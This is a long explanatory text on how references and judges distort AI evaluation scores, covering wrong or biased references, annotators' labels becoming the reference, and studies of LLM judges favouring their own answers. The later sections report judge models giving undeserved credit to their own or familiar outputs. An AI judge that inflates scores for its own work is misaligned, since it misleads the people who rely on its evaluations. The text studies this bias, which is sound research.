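There is little dispute that changing only the reference changes the scores of automatic metrics. COMET, a widely used metric trained to predict human ratings, takes the source, the translation and a reference as input. Gain and colleagues took 6,902 good translations and replaced each reference with one from a different sentence. The average score fell from .882 to .446. When they instead replaced the source and kept the right reference, the average fell only to .840, even though the translation was now unrelated to the source.

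A newer metric, XCOMET-XXL, made more use of the source. Its average score fell from .846 to .438 when the source was wrong and to .236 when the reference was wrong. Using an unrelated reference is an extreme change, so these figures show how much the metrics rely on a reference, not how much their scores would change between two good references.

Kim, Park and Kim made smaller changes to the references, such as replacing one person's name with another, and checked whether the ranking of nine translation systems changed. Most kinds of change reversed at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. Altered names reversed up to 8 pairs with a metric based on shared characters, and up to 3 with the two strongest learned metrics. These changes put errors into the reference, which raises the separate problem of incorrect references.

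Judge models sometimes ignore the reference. Lee and colleagues had 13 judges grade answers to factual questions, then replaced each reference with a wrong one and had the judges grade the same answers again. The judges were supposed to follow whatever reference they received. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the original references 98.5% of the time and with randomly chosen wrong ones 49.8% of the time. Half of the answers matched the new reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Across the judges, the largest drops in agreement came from rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference.

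How much a change of reference moves the score depends on the judge. GPT-5 followed the wrong references almost as reliably as the right ones, at 95.3% against 97.6%. The older GPT-4o often relied on its own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference, which weakens the premise for well-known facts. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made this worse on the science questions, widening the drop from 49 points to 66. Lee and colleagues' experiment covers only factual answers, so it doesn't show how much either judge would reward an open-ended answer for sharing the reference's examples or layout.

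### An annotator whose labels became the reference

Exact matching removes the judge's discretion, so the whole effect of a new reference shows up in the score. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examined a benchmark for finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators, A and B, independently labelled nearly every text, and the benchmark's makers then released one final set of labels as the reference. Expert reviewers also labelled a sample of 2,628 texts from scratch, which provided a second reasonable reference.

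The released reference was partly a copy of A's labels. A third round of labelling was meant to settle disagreements between A and B, but it didn't always take place. When it didn't, an undocumented rule kept A's labels 98.7% of the time. As a result, the released reference was identical to A's labels on 83.4% of the sampled texts and to B's on 76.1%. The reviewers' labels matched each annotator's on about 70.5%.

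Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated each annotator's labels as the output of a system and scored them with F1, a standard measure for this kind of task:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matching labels}}{\text{labels in the output} + \text{labels in the reference}}$$

Under the strict rule, a label matches only if it starts and ends at the same characters and names the same type of data. Suppose an output and a reference each contain ten labels and differ on one, where the output has "Anna Berg" and the reference has "Dr. Anna Berg". The F1 is 18/20, or 90%, even though both labels refer to the same person. According to Kulshreshtha and colleagues, the disagreement between A and B was mostly about boundaries like this one and rarely about whether something was personal data.

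Changing the reference lowered both scores, but A's fell further:

| | Released reference | Reviewers' reference | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

If both annotators had lost the same number of points, A's lead would not have changed. An **interaction test** checks whether it did. Kulshreshtha and colleagues drew 2,000 bootstrap samples of the texts and calculated A's lead under both references in each one. The lead shrank by 2.95 points, with a 95% interval from 1.97 to 3.87. Because the interval excludes zero, the change is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of texts.

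In Hindi, A led B by 3.97 points under the released reference but trailed by 1.30 under the reviewers' reference. The 95% interval for A's lead under the reviewers' reference runs from −4.39 to +1.55, so A could still be slightly ahead, and the reversal is not significant. But A's lead fell by 5.27 points between the two references, with an interval from 2.64 to 8.05, so the choice of reference clearly affected the comparison.

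The direct test of the change in A's lead matters here because a very small shift can move a lead across the threshold of significance. A's lead was significant under one reference and not under the other, but those two results alone don't establish that the reference made a difference.

The change in the lead was also significant in Portuguese, but not in the other four languages after correction for the number of tests. In Swedish, A's own score moved by only 0.78 points. The reviewers for Swedish agreed with A more often than with B, so both references favoured the same annotator. Two references with the same bias can make a score look more stable than it is.

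These figures don't carry over easily to AI models. Both outputs were human labellings made under the same guidelines, and A was scored against a reference that consisted largely of A's own labels. This is closer to the incorporation bias in the shunt study than to the student and teacher case. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the overlap by keeping only the texts where the released reference wasn't a copy of either annotator's labels. A's lead disappeared, as we would expect if it came from self-copying, but only 135 texts remained and the interval ran from −4.52 to +4.51. They recommend publishing the size of such shifts beside benchmark scores, since a process that didn't favour one annotator might produce a much smaller shift.

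### Models that learn an annotator's habits

A model could gain some of A's advantage by picking up A's habits from training data. Work from before the current generation of language models suggests this can happen. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowd workers. They trained BERT, then among the strongest language models, to solve each task.

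Telling the model who had written an example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and by less than two points on the other two datasets. The model could also often identify the most productive writers from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, its scores for recognising the top five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1.

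Geva and colleagues then tested the model on work by writers absent from its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was lower for some groups and higher for others.

Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers had simply produced harder questions. For each of the most productive writers, they moved a small share of that writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size the same. On both question sets, accuracy on the rest of the writer's examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain this rise, because the remaining questions were no easier than before, but the model had become familiar with the writer's phrasing.

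Unlike the translation studies, these tests changed the questions along with the answers, so they don't isolate the effect of a reference. They do show that a model can benefit when the same people write both its training and test data. The benefit was much smaller on MNLI, a set of about 400,000 sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and the more even spread of examples among its writers explain this. Its most productive writer wrote about 10% of the examples, compared with 24% for OpenBookQA.

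## When the reference is wrong or worse than the answer

A reference also limits how high a good answer can score. In the example with 100 questions, the teacher was right on 80. A model that answered all 100 correctly would match the teacher only on those 80, so it would score 80. Student A scored 90 with only 76 correct answers. To score 100, a model would have to repeat all 20 of the teacher's mistakes.

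The limit also shrinks the differences between good models. Suppose that a share e of the references are wrong, and that a candidate with accuracy a does equally well on all the questions and never shares the teacher's errors. Then

$$\text{score} = a(1 - e)$$

so a true gap of 10 points between two such candidates shows up as 8 points when 20% of the references are wrong. A smaller gap is easier for shared errors or a similar style to reverse.

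On open-ended tasks, even a correct reference can lead a judge to underrate a better answer. Under the scale in *Judge's Verdict*, an answer that improves on the reference can get at most 4, the same as a copy, and may get only 2 because it matches in part. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured this effect with news summaries. Showing the judge the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article erased 82% of that gain. The judge was probably treating differences from the reference as errors, even where the article supported them.

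### How often correct answers lose points

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) estimates how often this happens with factual questions. Annotators checked 400 of 998 answers from five older systems by looking up the facts without seeing the references. About 30% of the answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong were correct, while only about 4% of those marked right were wrong.

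A judge that saw only the references also rejected correct answers more often (about 20%) than it accepted wrong ones (about 3%). In earlier tests, Feng and colleagues traced most of the false rejections to references that left out acceptable answers. Their own grader accepts answers that match the reference and checks the rest against Wikipedia. On average, it took 0.08 points out of 1 from correct answers, compared with 0.20 for the reference-only judge, but it gave wrong answers 0.07 points, compared with 0.03.

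Labelling errors that all go in one direction can change which method scores better. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence in its answers with adjusted versions of that confidence. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and a label of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The adjusted confidence scored 0.239 better with labels from exact matching, but 0.103 worse with human labels for the same answers. Exact matching marked 48 of the 115 correct answers wrong and none of the 26 wrong answers right, which favoured whichever method was less confident. On a fresh set of questions, the disadvantage under human labels was 0.017, which could be due to chance.

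Wrong references are also common in tests that experts wrote. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers and 95 to graders that had rejected correct answers. Only the remaining 19 were real mistakes.

On four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions where OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong reference that this model had matched. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, allows a cleaner comparison because Ansari and colleagues kept the same judge and changed only the questions and references. After experts repaired 29 questions and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, Claude Fable 5's from 53.5% to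 85.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 50.5% to 78.1%. The models' ranking stayed the same, but Fable 5's lead over Gemini grew from 3 points to 7, and its gap to GPT-5.6-Sol shrank from 7.5 points to 2.

On PHYBench, another of the six, the grader caused most of the trouble. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave no credit because it scores an answer by how many edits would turn its formula into the reference's.

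Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol on this benchmark by 46.5% to 26.5%. After the reviewers dropped 13 faulty questions and Ansari and colleagues replaced the grader, Gemini scored 89.9% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90.2%. Dropping questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed helped it, but most of its rise came from the new grader, since it would have scored about 78% even if those 13 counted as failures. Gemini's original 20-point lead probably came largely from how the two models wrote their formulas.

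Specialists make mistakes in their own areas too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution from the expert who contributed it. They first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had answered correctly. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions to these problems. After the corrections, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

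Without this second check, Astra would have lost points for correct answers that differed from the experts' wrong ones. The checks started from Astra's apparent errors, so a wrong expert solution that Astra had matched could have gone unnoticed. Such matches should be rare, since the answers were numbers that are hard to guess, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems and could have picked up the same mistake.

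### Correct, wrong and irrelevant references

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how judges handle a wrong reference by having them grade the same answers with different references. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023 and pays $21,000 in total. The lease costs $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to the end of December is $7,875.

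Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, for which GPT-4 had written the references. They found that 15 of the references were faulty. Some gave a wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The researchers corrected all 15 before running their tests.

Six models each answered the 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators labelled each response, and a response with any wrong part counted as incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges.

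In the pairwise test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which one was right and the other wrong. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, depended on whether it could answer the question itself:

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
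| A human expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The judge's own answer helped a little as a reference when it was right. When it was wrong, agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16, which could be chance for a single judge. But four of the five judges did worse with their own reference on questions they had got wrong, and none did better. This matters because GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly, so about a third of its own references there would have been wrong.

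The human expert's answer made the largest difference on the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer. It also let weak judges beat stronger ones. With a human reference, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the annotators more often than GPT-4o, a much larger model, did without one.

Human references might have worked better because people wrote them or because they were correct. Krumdick and colleagues separated the two by taking only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and using its answers as references. They also edited the human references to contain an error while keeping the style, and tried references from unrelated questions. Across all five judges, agreement with the annotators was as follows:

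| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written and correct | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Whether the reference was correct mattered far more than whether a human wrote it. Introducing an error into a human reference lowered kappa by 0.48, while using a reference written by GPT-4o instead lowered it by 0.08, which is within the margin of error. Even 0.08 may overstate the effect of human authorship, because the annotators saw the human reference when they labelled the responses, and so their labels and the judge's verdicts relied partly on the same text.

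A reference with a subtle error was also worse than an irrelevant one. Judges could apparently detect that an answer to another question didn't apply, but they followed the edited references and marked correct answers wrong. With a wrong reference, judges that had answered the question correctly themselves did no better than those that hadn't (kappa of 0.22 versus 0.24).

On questions with a definite answer, a student gains much more from sharing the reference's conclusions than from sharing its style. The edited references kept the human style and still misled the judges. High scores on such questions are therefore less likely to come from imitating style, and shared errors become a more serious explanation. Krumdick and colleagues left out MT-Bench's creative and conversational questions, where style could count for more.

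### When a judge overrules the reference

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o often overruled false references that contradicted its own knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges do this occasionally, but when judges departed from a wrong reference, it was mostly because they made reasoning mistakes, such as claiming that two different answers agreed.

The kind of error in the reference explains at least part of the difference. Lee and colleagues' random replacements could be absurd, such as the name of someone who never played football for a question about a goalkeeper. They also tried plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, such as a different goalkeeper's name. On the science questions, the plausible mistakes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in following the reference by 22 points, and the random replacements lowered it by 49. A teacher's mistakes will usually be plausible, so judges will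 probably resist them less than the 49-point drop suggests.

Lee and colleagues also looked at questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared. A judge will therefore catch some mistakes in a reference that it wouldn't make itself, but it has no basis for rejecting a mistake that matches its own answer. If the judge and the reference come from the same model, as in MT-Bench, the judge offers little protection against errors in the reference.

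A judge's confidence in its own answer also affects whether it follows the reference. Judges were less likely to follow references that named famous people than those that named obscure ones, and less likely to follow references on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. This is a problem for evaluators because hard benchmarks consist largely of questions the judge knows little about, where it will tend to accept whatever reference it is given.

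Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Training had a larger effect. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points, while a version trained to reason before answering lost 14. Together with GPT-5's small losses, this suggests that newer judges follow references more closely. That makes them better at the task as Lee and colleagues define it, but also more likely to reject correct answers when the reference is wrong.

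These results show that judges don't always reward resemblance to the reference, but a teacher's student still has an advantage. In the example with 100 questions, Student A won mainly because B's corrections of the teacher were counted as errors. A judge that only rejected shared mistakes would still rank A first. To rank B first, it would also have to give B credit for its corrections.

### Human translations that machines outrank

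Machine translation researchers can check how good their references are, because the annual WMT competition sometimes grades the human reference along with the machine translations. Its raters mark each error and its severity, under a scheme called MQM. Kim, Park and Kim compared these ratings by campaign, meaning one language pair in one year. They found that the human reference ranked first in five of six campaigns in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

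The languages changed between years, so the totals aren't a pure trend, but English to German appeared every year. Its two references ranked 1st and 3rd of 16 entries in 2022, its one reference ranked 1st of 13 in 2023, and its two references ranked 6th and 9th of 19 in 2024. Different translators wrote them, which could account for some of the fall. Even so, a metric that uses the 9th-ranked translation as its reference is comparing the best systems' translations with a worse one.

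Across the campaigns, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error. Many of these errors were minor or stylistic. A wrong name, however, is plainly an error and can be easy to overlook. In the three campaigns that counted them separately, errors in names made up between 3% and 15% of all errors in the references.

To see whether automatic metrics notice such errors, Kim, Park and Kim kept each machine translation the same and altered its reference in one of seven ways. They then counted how often the score went up. A good metric should rarely give a higher score when the reference gets worse. For most kinds of damage, including typing errors and reversed negations, scores seldom rose. Replaced names were the exception:

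| Metric | Segments that scored higher after names changed in the reference |
|---|---|
| chrF (counts shared strings of characters) | 98% |
| BERTScore (compares the meanings of words) | 95% |
| UniTE (trained metric) | 65% |
| XCOMET-XXL (trained metric) | 27% |
| MetricX-24-XXL (trained metric) | 23% |

The chrF result is hard to trust. The machine translation still contains the original name, so changing the name in the reference should leave fewer characters in common and lower the score. Instead, the score rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. The rise was also largest where the fewest names changed and smallest where the most did.

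One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5, which made these changes, also reworded the rest of the sentence and brought it closer to the machine translation. Much of the increase would then come from two machine-written texts resembling each other, and the trained metrics would have benefited too. The percentages would therefore overstate how badly the metrics handle names. The changes in system rankings that Kim, Park and Kim found with altered names have the same problem.

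They also tested references with naturally occurring errors. For English to German in 2024, they took 288 segments where one human translation had no errors and scored it against the other human translation. These correct translations averaged 59.9 chrF when the reference also had no errors, but 52.2 when it had errors.

XCOMET-XXL's average also fell, from .961 to .910. But the average for CometKiwi, a related metric that doesn't use the reference, fell from .963 to .895. The segments with flawed references were therefore probably harder to translate or score, which may also explain some of the fall in chrF. The result is consistent with the idea that a bad reference lowers a good translation's score, but we can't tell from it by how much.

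### Judging without a reference

Removing the reference removes its errors, but judges then tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in tests across three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. On a subset with human labels, these changes generally brought the judges closer to people's verdicts, so the judges weren't just deferring to whatever reference they received.

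Scores given without a reference also separate candidates poorly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ratings from 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, since most answers looked good in isolation. They varied when the same judge rated the same answer again.

Giving credit for wrong answers helps weak candidates most, because they have more of them. If a judge passes a share f of wrong answers and fails a share g of right ones, a candidate with true accuracy a gets

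$$\text{score} = a(1 - g) + (1 - a)f$$

and the gap between two candidates shrinks to 1 − f − g of its true size. In practice f will also differ between candidates, because some write more convincing wrong answers than others.

A judge that has the right answer can still pass wrong answers and fail right ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell materials, of which 20.4% were correct. With the answer key, a small model, Qwen3-8B, passed 17.0% of the wrong answers and failed 7.3% of the right ones. As a result, it put overall accuracy at 32.5%, and a true 10-point gap in accuracy would have appeared as about 7.6 points. With the same key, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 99.4% of the answers correctly. Without the key, neither Qwen3-8B nor the larger Qwen3-14B could reliably tell right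 answers from wrong ones.

Krumdick and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many references can be wrong before a judge does better with none. Kappa was 0.61 with correct references from GPT-4o, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with wrong ones. If agreement falls in proportion to the share of wrong references, GPT-4o's references would stop helping once about 38% of them were wrong. Correct human references gave a kappa of 0.69, which would raise the limit to about 48%. These are only estimates, because kappa doesn't average this neatly, but 15 of MT-Bench's 40 references are faulty, which is close to the lower limit.

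Both limits apply to how well a judge agrees with people across all candidates. A model trained on the outputs of the references' author can gain an unfair lead even when the error rate is much lower.

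## When the judge prefers its own answers

An evaluator could try to remove that unfair lead by dropping the reference, but the judge's only standard would then be what it learned in training. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, judges without a reference gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own.

### The hidden reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, explain how this happens with automatic metrics. A translation system is in effect a function that scores every possible translation of a sentence, plus a search for the one with the highest score. A metric that needs no reference also scores a translation given only the source sentence. It could therefore work as a translation system itself, and some translation must be its favourite:

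$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y} M(x, y)$$

Here x is the source, y a possible translation, M the metric, and y* the translation of x that M scores highest. No system can score higher on M than one that always outputs y*, so y* works as a hidden reference, even though nobody has checked whether it is a good translation.

The metric Prism-src shows this most directly. It is a translation model that scores a translation by the average log-probability it assigns to the words, so a score closer to zero is better. Deutsch and colleagues used the model to search for its most probable translations. One German sentence means that a man isn't ill but has quite a hangover. The model's version ended "he has only one powerful cat", because *Kater* means both "hangover" and "tomcat". The model gave this version −0.4 and the human translation −1.6.

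Translations found this way got the best Prism-src scores in every language pair but only average scores from BLEURT, a trained metric that uses a human reference. For German to English, Prism-src scored all but one of the competing systems above the human translation.

Deutsch and colleagues then took the output that each metric scored highest and used it as a reference, scoring the competing systems against it with BERTScore. On average, the BERTScore results correlated at 0.95 with the systems' Prism-src scores. For COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, the figure was 0.92. A similar test on summaries, with other metrics, gave 0.88.

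These correlations alone don't prove an unfair bias, because good systems would resemble a good hidden reference and deserve their high scores. A 2021 study by Agrawal and others found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high for resembling its own translations. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it didn't harm those rankings. The low scores for human translations are stronger evidence if those translations really were better, which Deutsch and colleagues assumed without testing. The problem seemed milder with COMET-QE, possibly because it was trained on human ratings.

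Unlike Prism-src, which reports how probable an answer is, a judge model writes a verdict, so the answer it rates highest needn't be the one it would write. It takes experiments to find out whether a judge favours its own answers.

### What counts as self-preference

Suppose judge J scores its own answer and another model's answer to the same question. Its self-preference is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,s_J(x, y_J) - s_J(x, y_K) \;\middle|\; Q(x, y_J) = Q(x, y_K)\,\right]$$

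where x is the question, y_J the judge's answer, y_K the other model's answer, s_J the judge's score and Q the quality. In words, it is the average extra credit that the judge gives its own answers when the two are equally good.

The first estimates could not meet that condition. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the votes of model judges with those of human raters. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than the human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the data were limited.

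A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. They can also keep the answer fixed and change the judge, or compare answers that other graders consider equally good.

If the extra credit is undeserved, the judge may be giving it because it recognizes the text as its own. In that case, changing the claimed author but not the text should change the score.

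The judge may instead give higher scores to **familiar text**, meaning text it can easily predict. Its own writing is usually the most familiar, but if familiarity explains the preference, an equally predictable answer from another model should get the same advantage. To test this, researchers need answers of equal quality that the judge did not write and that vary in how easily it can predict them.

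If a judge prefers its own answers because they are familiar, a teacher model may also favor its student's answers. The teacher did not write them, but they may be almost as familiar to it as its own.

### When the judge's answers really are better

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, so every answer could be checked as right or wrong. More accurate models chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 between accuracy and self-preference, and their preference was usually justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem and only one of the two solutions was correct, its own was correct 97% of the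 time.

But when it was wrong and its opponent was right, the same model chose its own solution 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because it was seldom the one that was wrong. If it were wrong in 4 of every 100 pairs with exactly one correct solution, it would wrongly choose its own solution between 3 and 4 times and correctly choose it up to 96 times.

Even the 86% doesn't establish self-preference, because a judge will often accept a mistake that matches its own answer, whoever made it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions where the judge's answer was worse than its opponent's, replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to that opponent, and measured

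$$\Delta = P_J(\text{own worse answer wins}) - P_J(\text{other model's worse answer wins})$$

where P_J is the probability that the judge votes for the answer. If the judge is merely bad at grading that question, Δ should be close to zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reruns of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

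The 10.4% is a share of the whole probability that a judge votes for its own worse answer, which would be 50% even for a judge that tossed a coin. So the result doesn't mean that nine-tenths of a proven bias disappeared. The remaining gap can be large in percentage points. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 62.0%, 19.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Within the Qwen family, this gap grew with each increase in model size, starting at 2.8 points for the 3B model.

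Evaluators also can't ignore the part of the preference that the control removes, because a judge that accepts its own mistake from any model still rewards models that share its errors, even if it isn't favouring itself. Roytburg and colleagues also tried limiting the control to answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar, though less precise, so the remaining preference was probably not just the judge's belief in its own conclusion.

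It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the control in place, and some Qwen judges favoured their own answers more after reasoning.

### Marking one criterion at a time

A rubric divides grading into separate yes-or-no criteria, which might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models as both candidates and judges. For 177 programming problems, each criterion was whether the program would pass a particular test, so running the program gave the true answer. Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge marked a failed test as passed, then divided that rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs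 from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Ratio on programming tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio can be high when the error rate on other models' programs is low. A judge that wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20, and so would one with rates of 0.1% and 2%.

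GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, since a model that programs well fails mainly on difficult problems. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in every group with usable cases, although the intervals were wide.

This control doesn't rule out the explanation that GPT-5 misread a problem the same way when writing the program and when judging it. Other models would be less likely to share that misreading, so their average accuracy wouldn't reveal it. In that case, GPT-5 would be judging the program against its own understanding of the problem, which serves as a hidden reference.

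The effect was much smaller on simple instructions such as avoiding commas, where the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47 and most were within the margin of error. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favoured themselves more when choosing between two whole answers than when marking answers against criteria, so rubrics seem to reduce the bias.

Many of the criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, are matters of opinion. After adjustment for general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers more than 4 points out of 100 higher than the majority verdict of five judges, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama judges showed no clear preference for their own answers.

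### The same medical answer before eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. The measure of bias for each answer was

$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own judge}$$

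with 1 as the best rank. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured themselves, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7.

Part of the 1.22 comes from the way ranks work. When a judge moves its own answer up by d places, the other seven answers move down by d places in total, an average of d/7 each. If every judge has the same bias, an answer gains d places from its own judge and loses an average of d/7 with each of the others, so the measured difference is 8d/7. A difference of 1.22 therefore corresponds to judges moving their own answers up by about 1.07 places.

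Ranks also limit how much bias a strong model can show. Claude Opus 5's difference was only 0.97, but the other judges gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0. It ranked itself first almost every time, so the difference could hardly have been larger. This makes its difference hard to compare with Sol's.

Comparing judges' scores on the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but the judges may still apply different standards. Sol may reward a quality that the other models miss, and write answers that have it. Ratings from physicians could show whether Sol's scores or the other judges' were more accurate, but that part of the study was incomplete.

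Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, matched answers on quality. Two separate judge models scored every answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if its average scores were within 0.25 points. Experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with this matching on 80% of deliberately difficult pairs. For each judge, Yang and colleagues then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include its own answers. Across 20 models, more capable models often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more.

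On the tasks that Roytburg and colleagues reran, controlling for quality removes most of the apparent self-preference. About a tenth of it remains on average, and much more for some large models. On open-ended medical questions, a self-preference of about one place in a ranking of eight remains, though some of that may be a legitimate difference in taste.

### Does the judge recognise its own text?

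The best-known evidence that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them comes from a 2024 study of news summaries by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. Judges that were better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. Fine-tuning models to change how well they recognised their own work changed the preference roughly in proportion.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary comparisons with their control, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for another model's, which casts doubt on whether those two judges favoured their own summaries unfairly. But Pombal and colleagues also found that judges with better self-recognition showed more self-preference, so the correlation doesn't depend on the original study alone.

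A correlation can't show that recognition causes the preference, because a model with a distinctive style might recognise its own work and prefer it for other reasons. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated authorship from writing style by having ten models select story elements instead of writing stories. Each model chose 20 elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

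The selections contained none of the models' own wording, but they still differed by model. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and found an average self-preference of 0.003 points across eight judges. They left out the other two because those judges gave almost everything similar marks. Such a judge will seem to favour itself whenever its own work is weak, because it gives weak work about the same mark as everything else. Including those two judges raised the estimate to 0.18, but an analysis that let the bias vary between judges found no significant effect even with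 all ten.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. The judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. In a second test, on research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall score by only 0.20 and slightly lowered the feasibility score.

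Labels had the opposite effect in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the average bias on 200 questions fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The form of the label may explain the difference, since "your own" is explicit but a judge may not recognize a model's name as its own. Neither study tested this explanation.

The two studies show that a belief about authorship can change a score, but a judge can favour its own answers without being told which ones it wrote. It may recognise its style in anonymous answers. If that were the main cause, though, one would expect names to strengthen the bias by removing any doubt about who wrote them.

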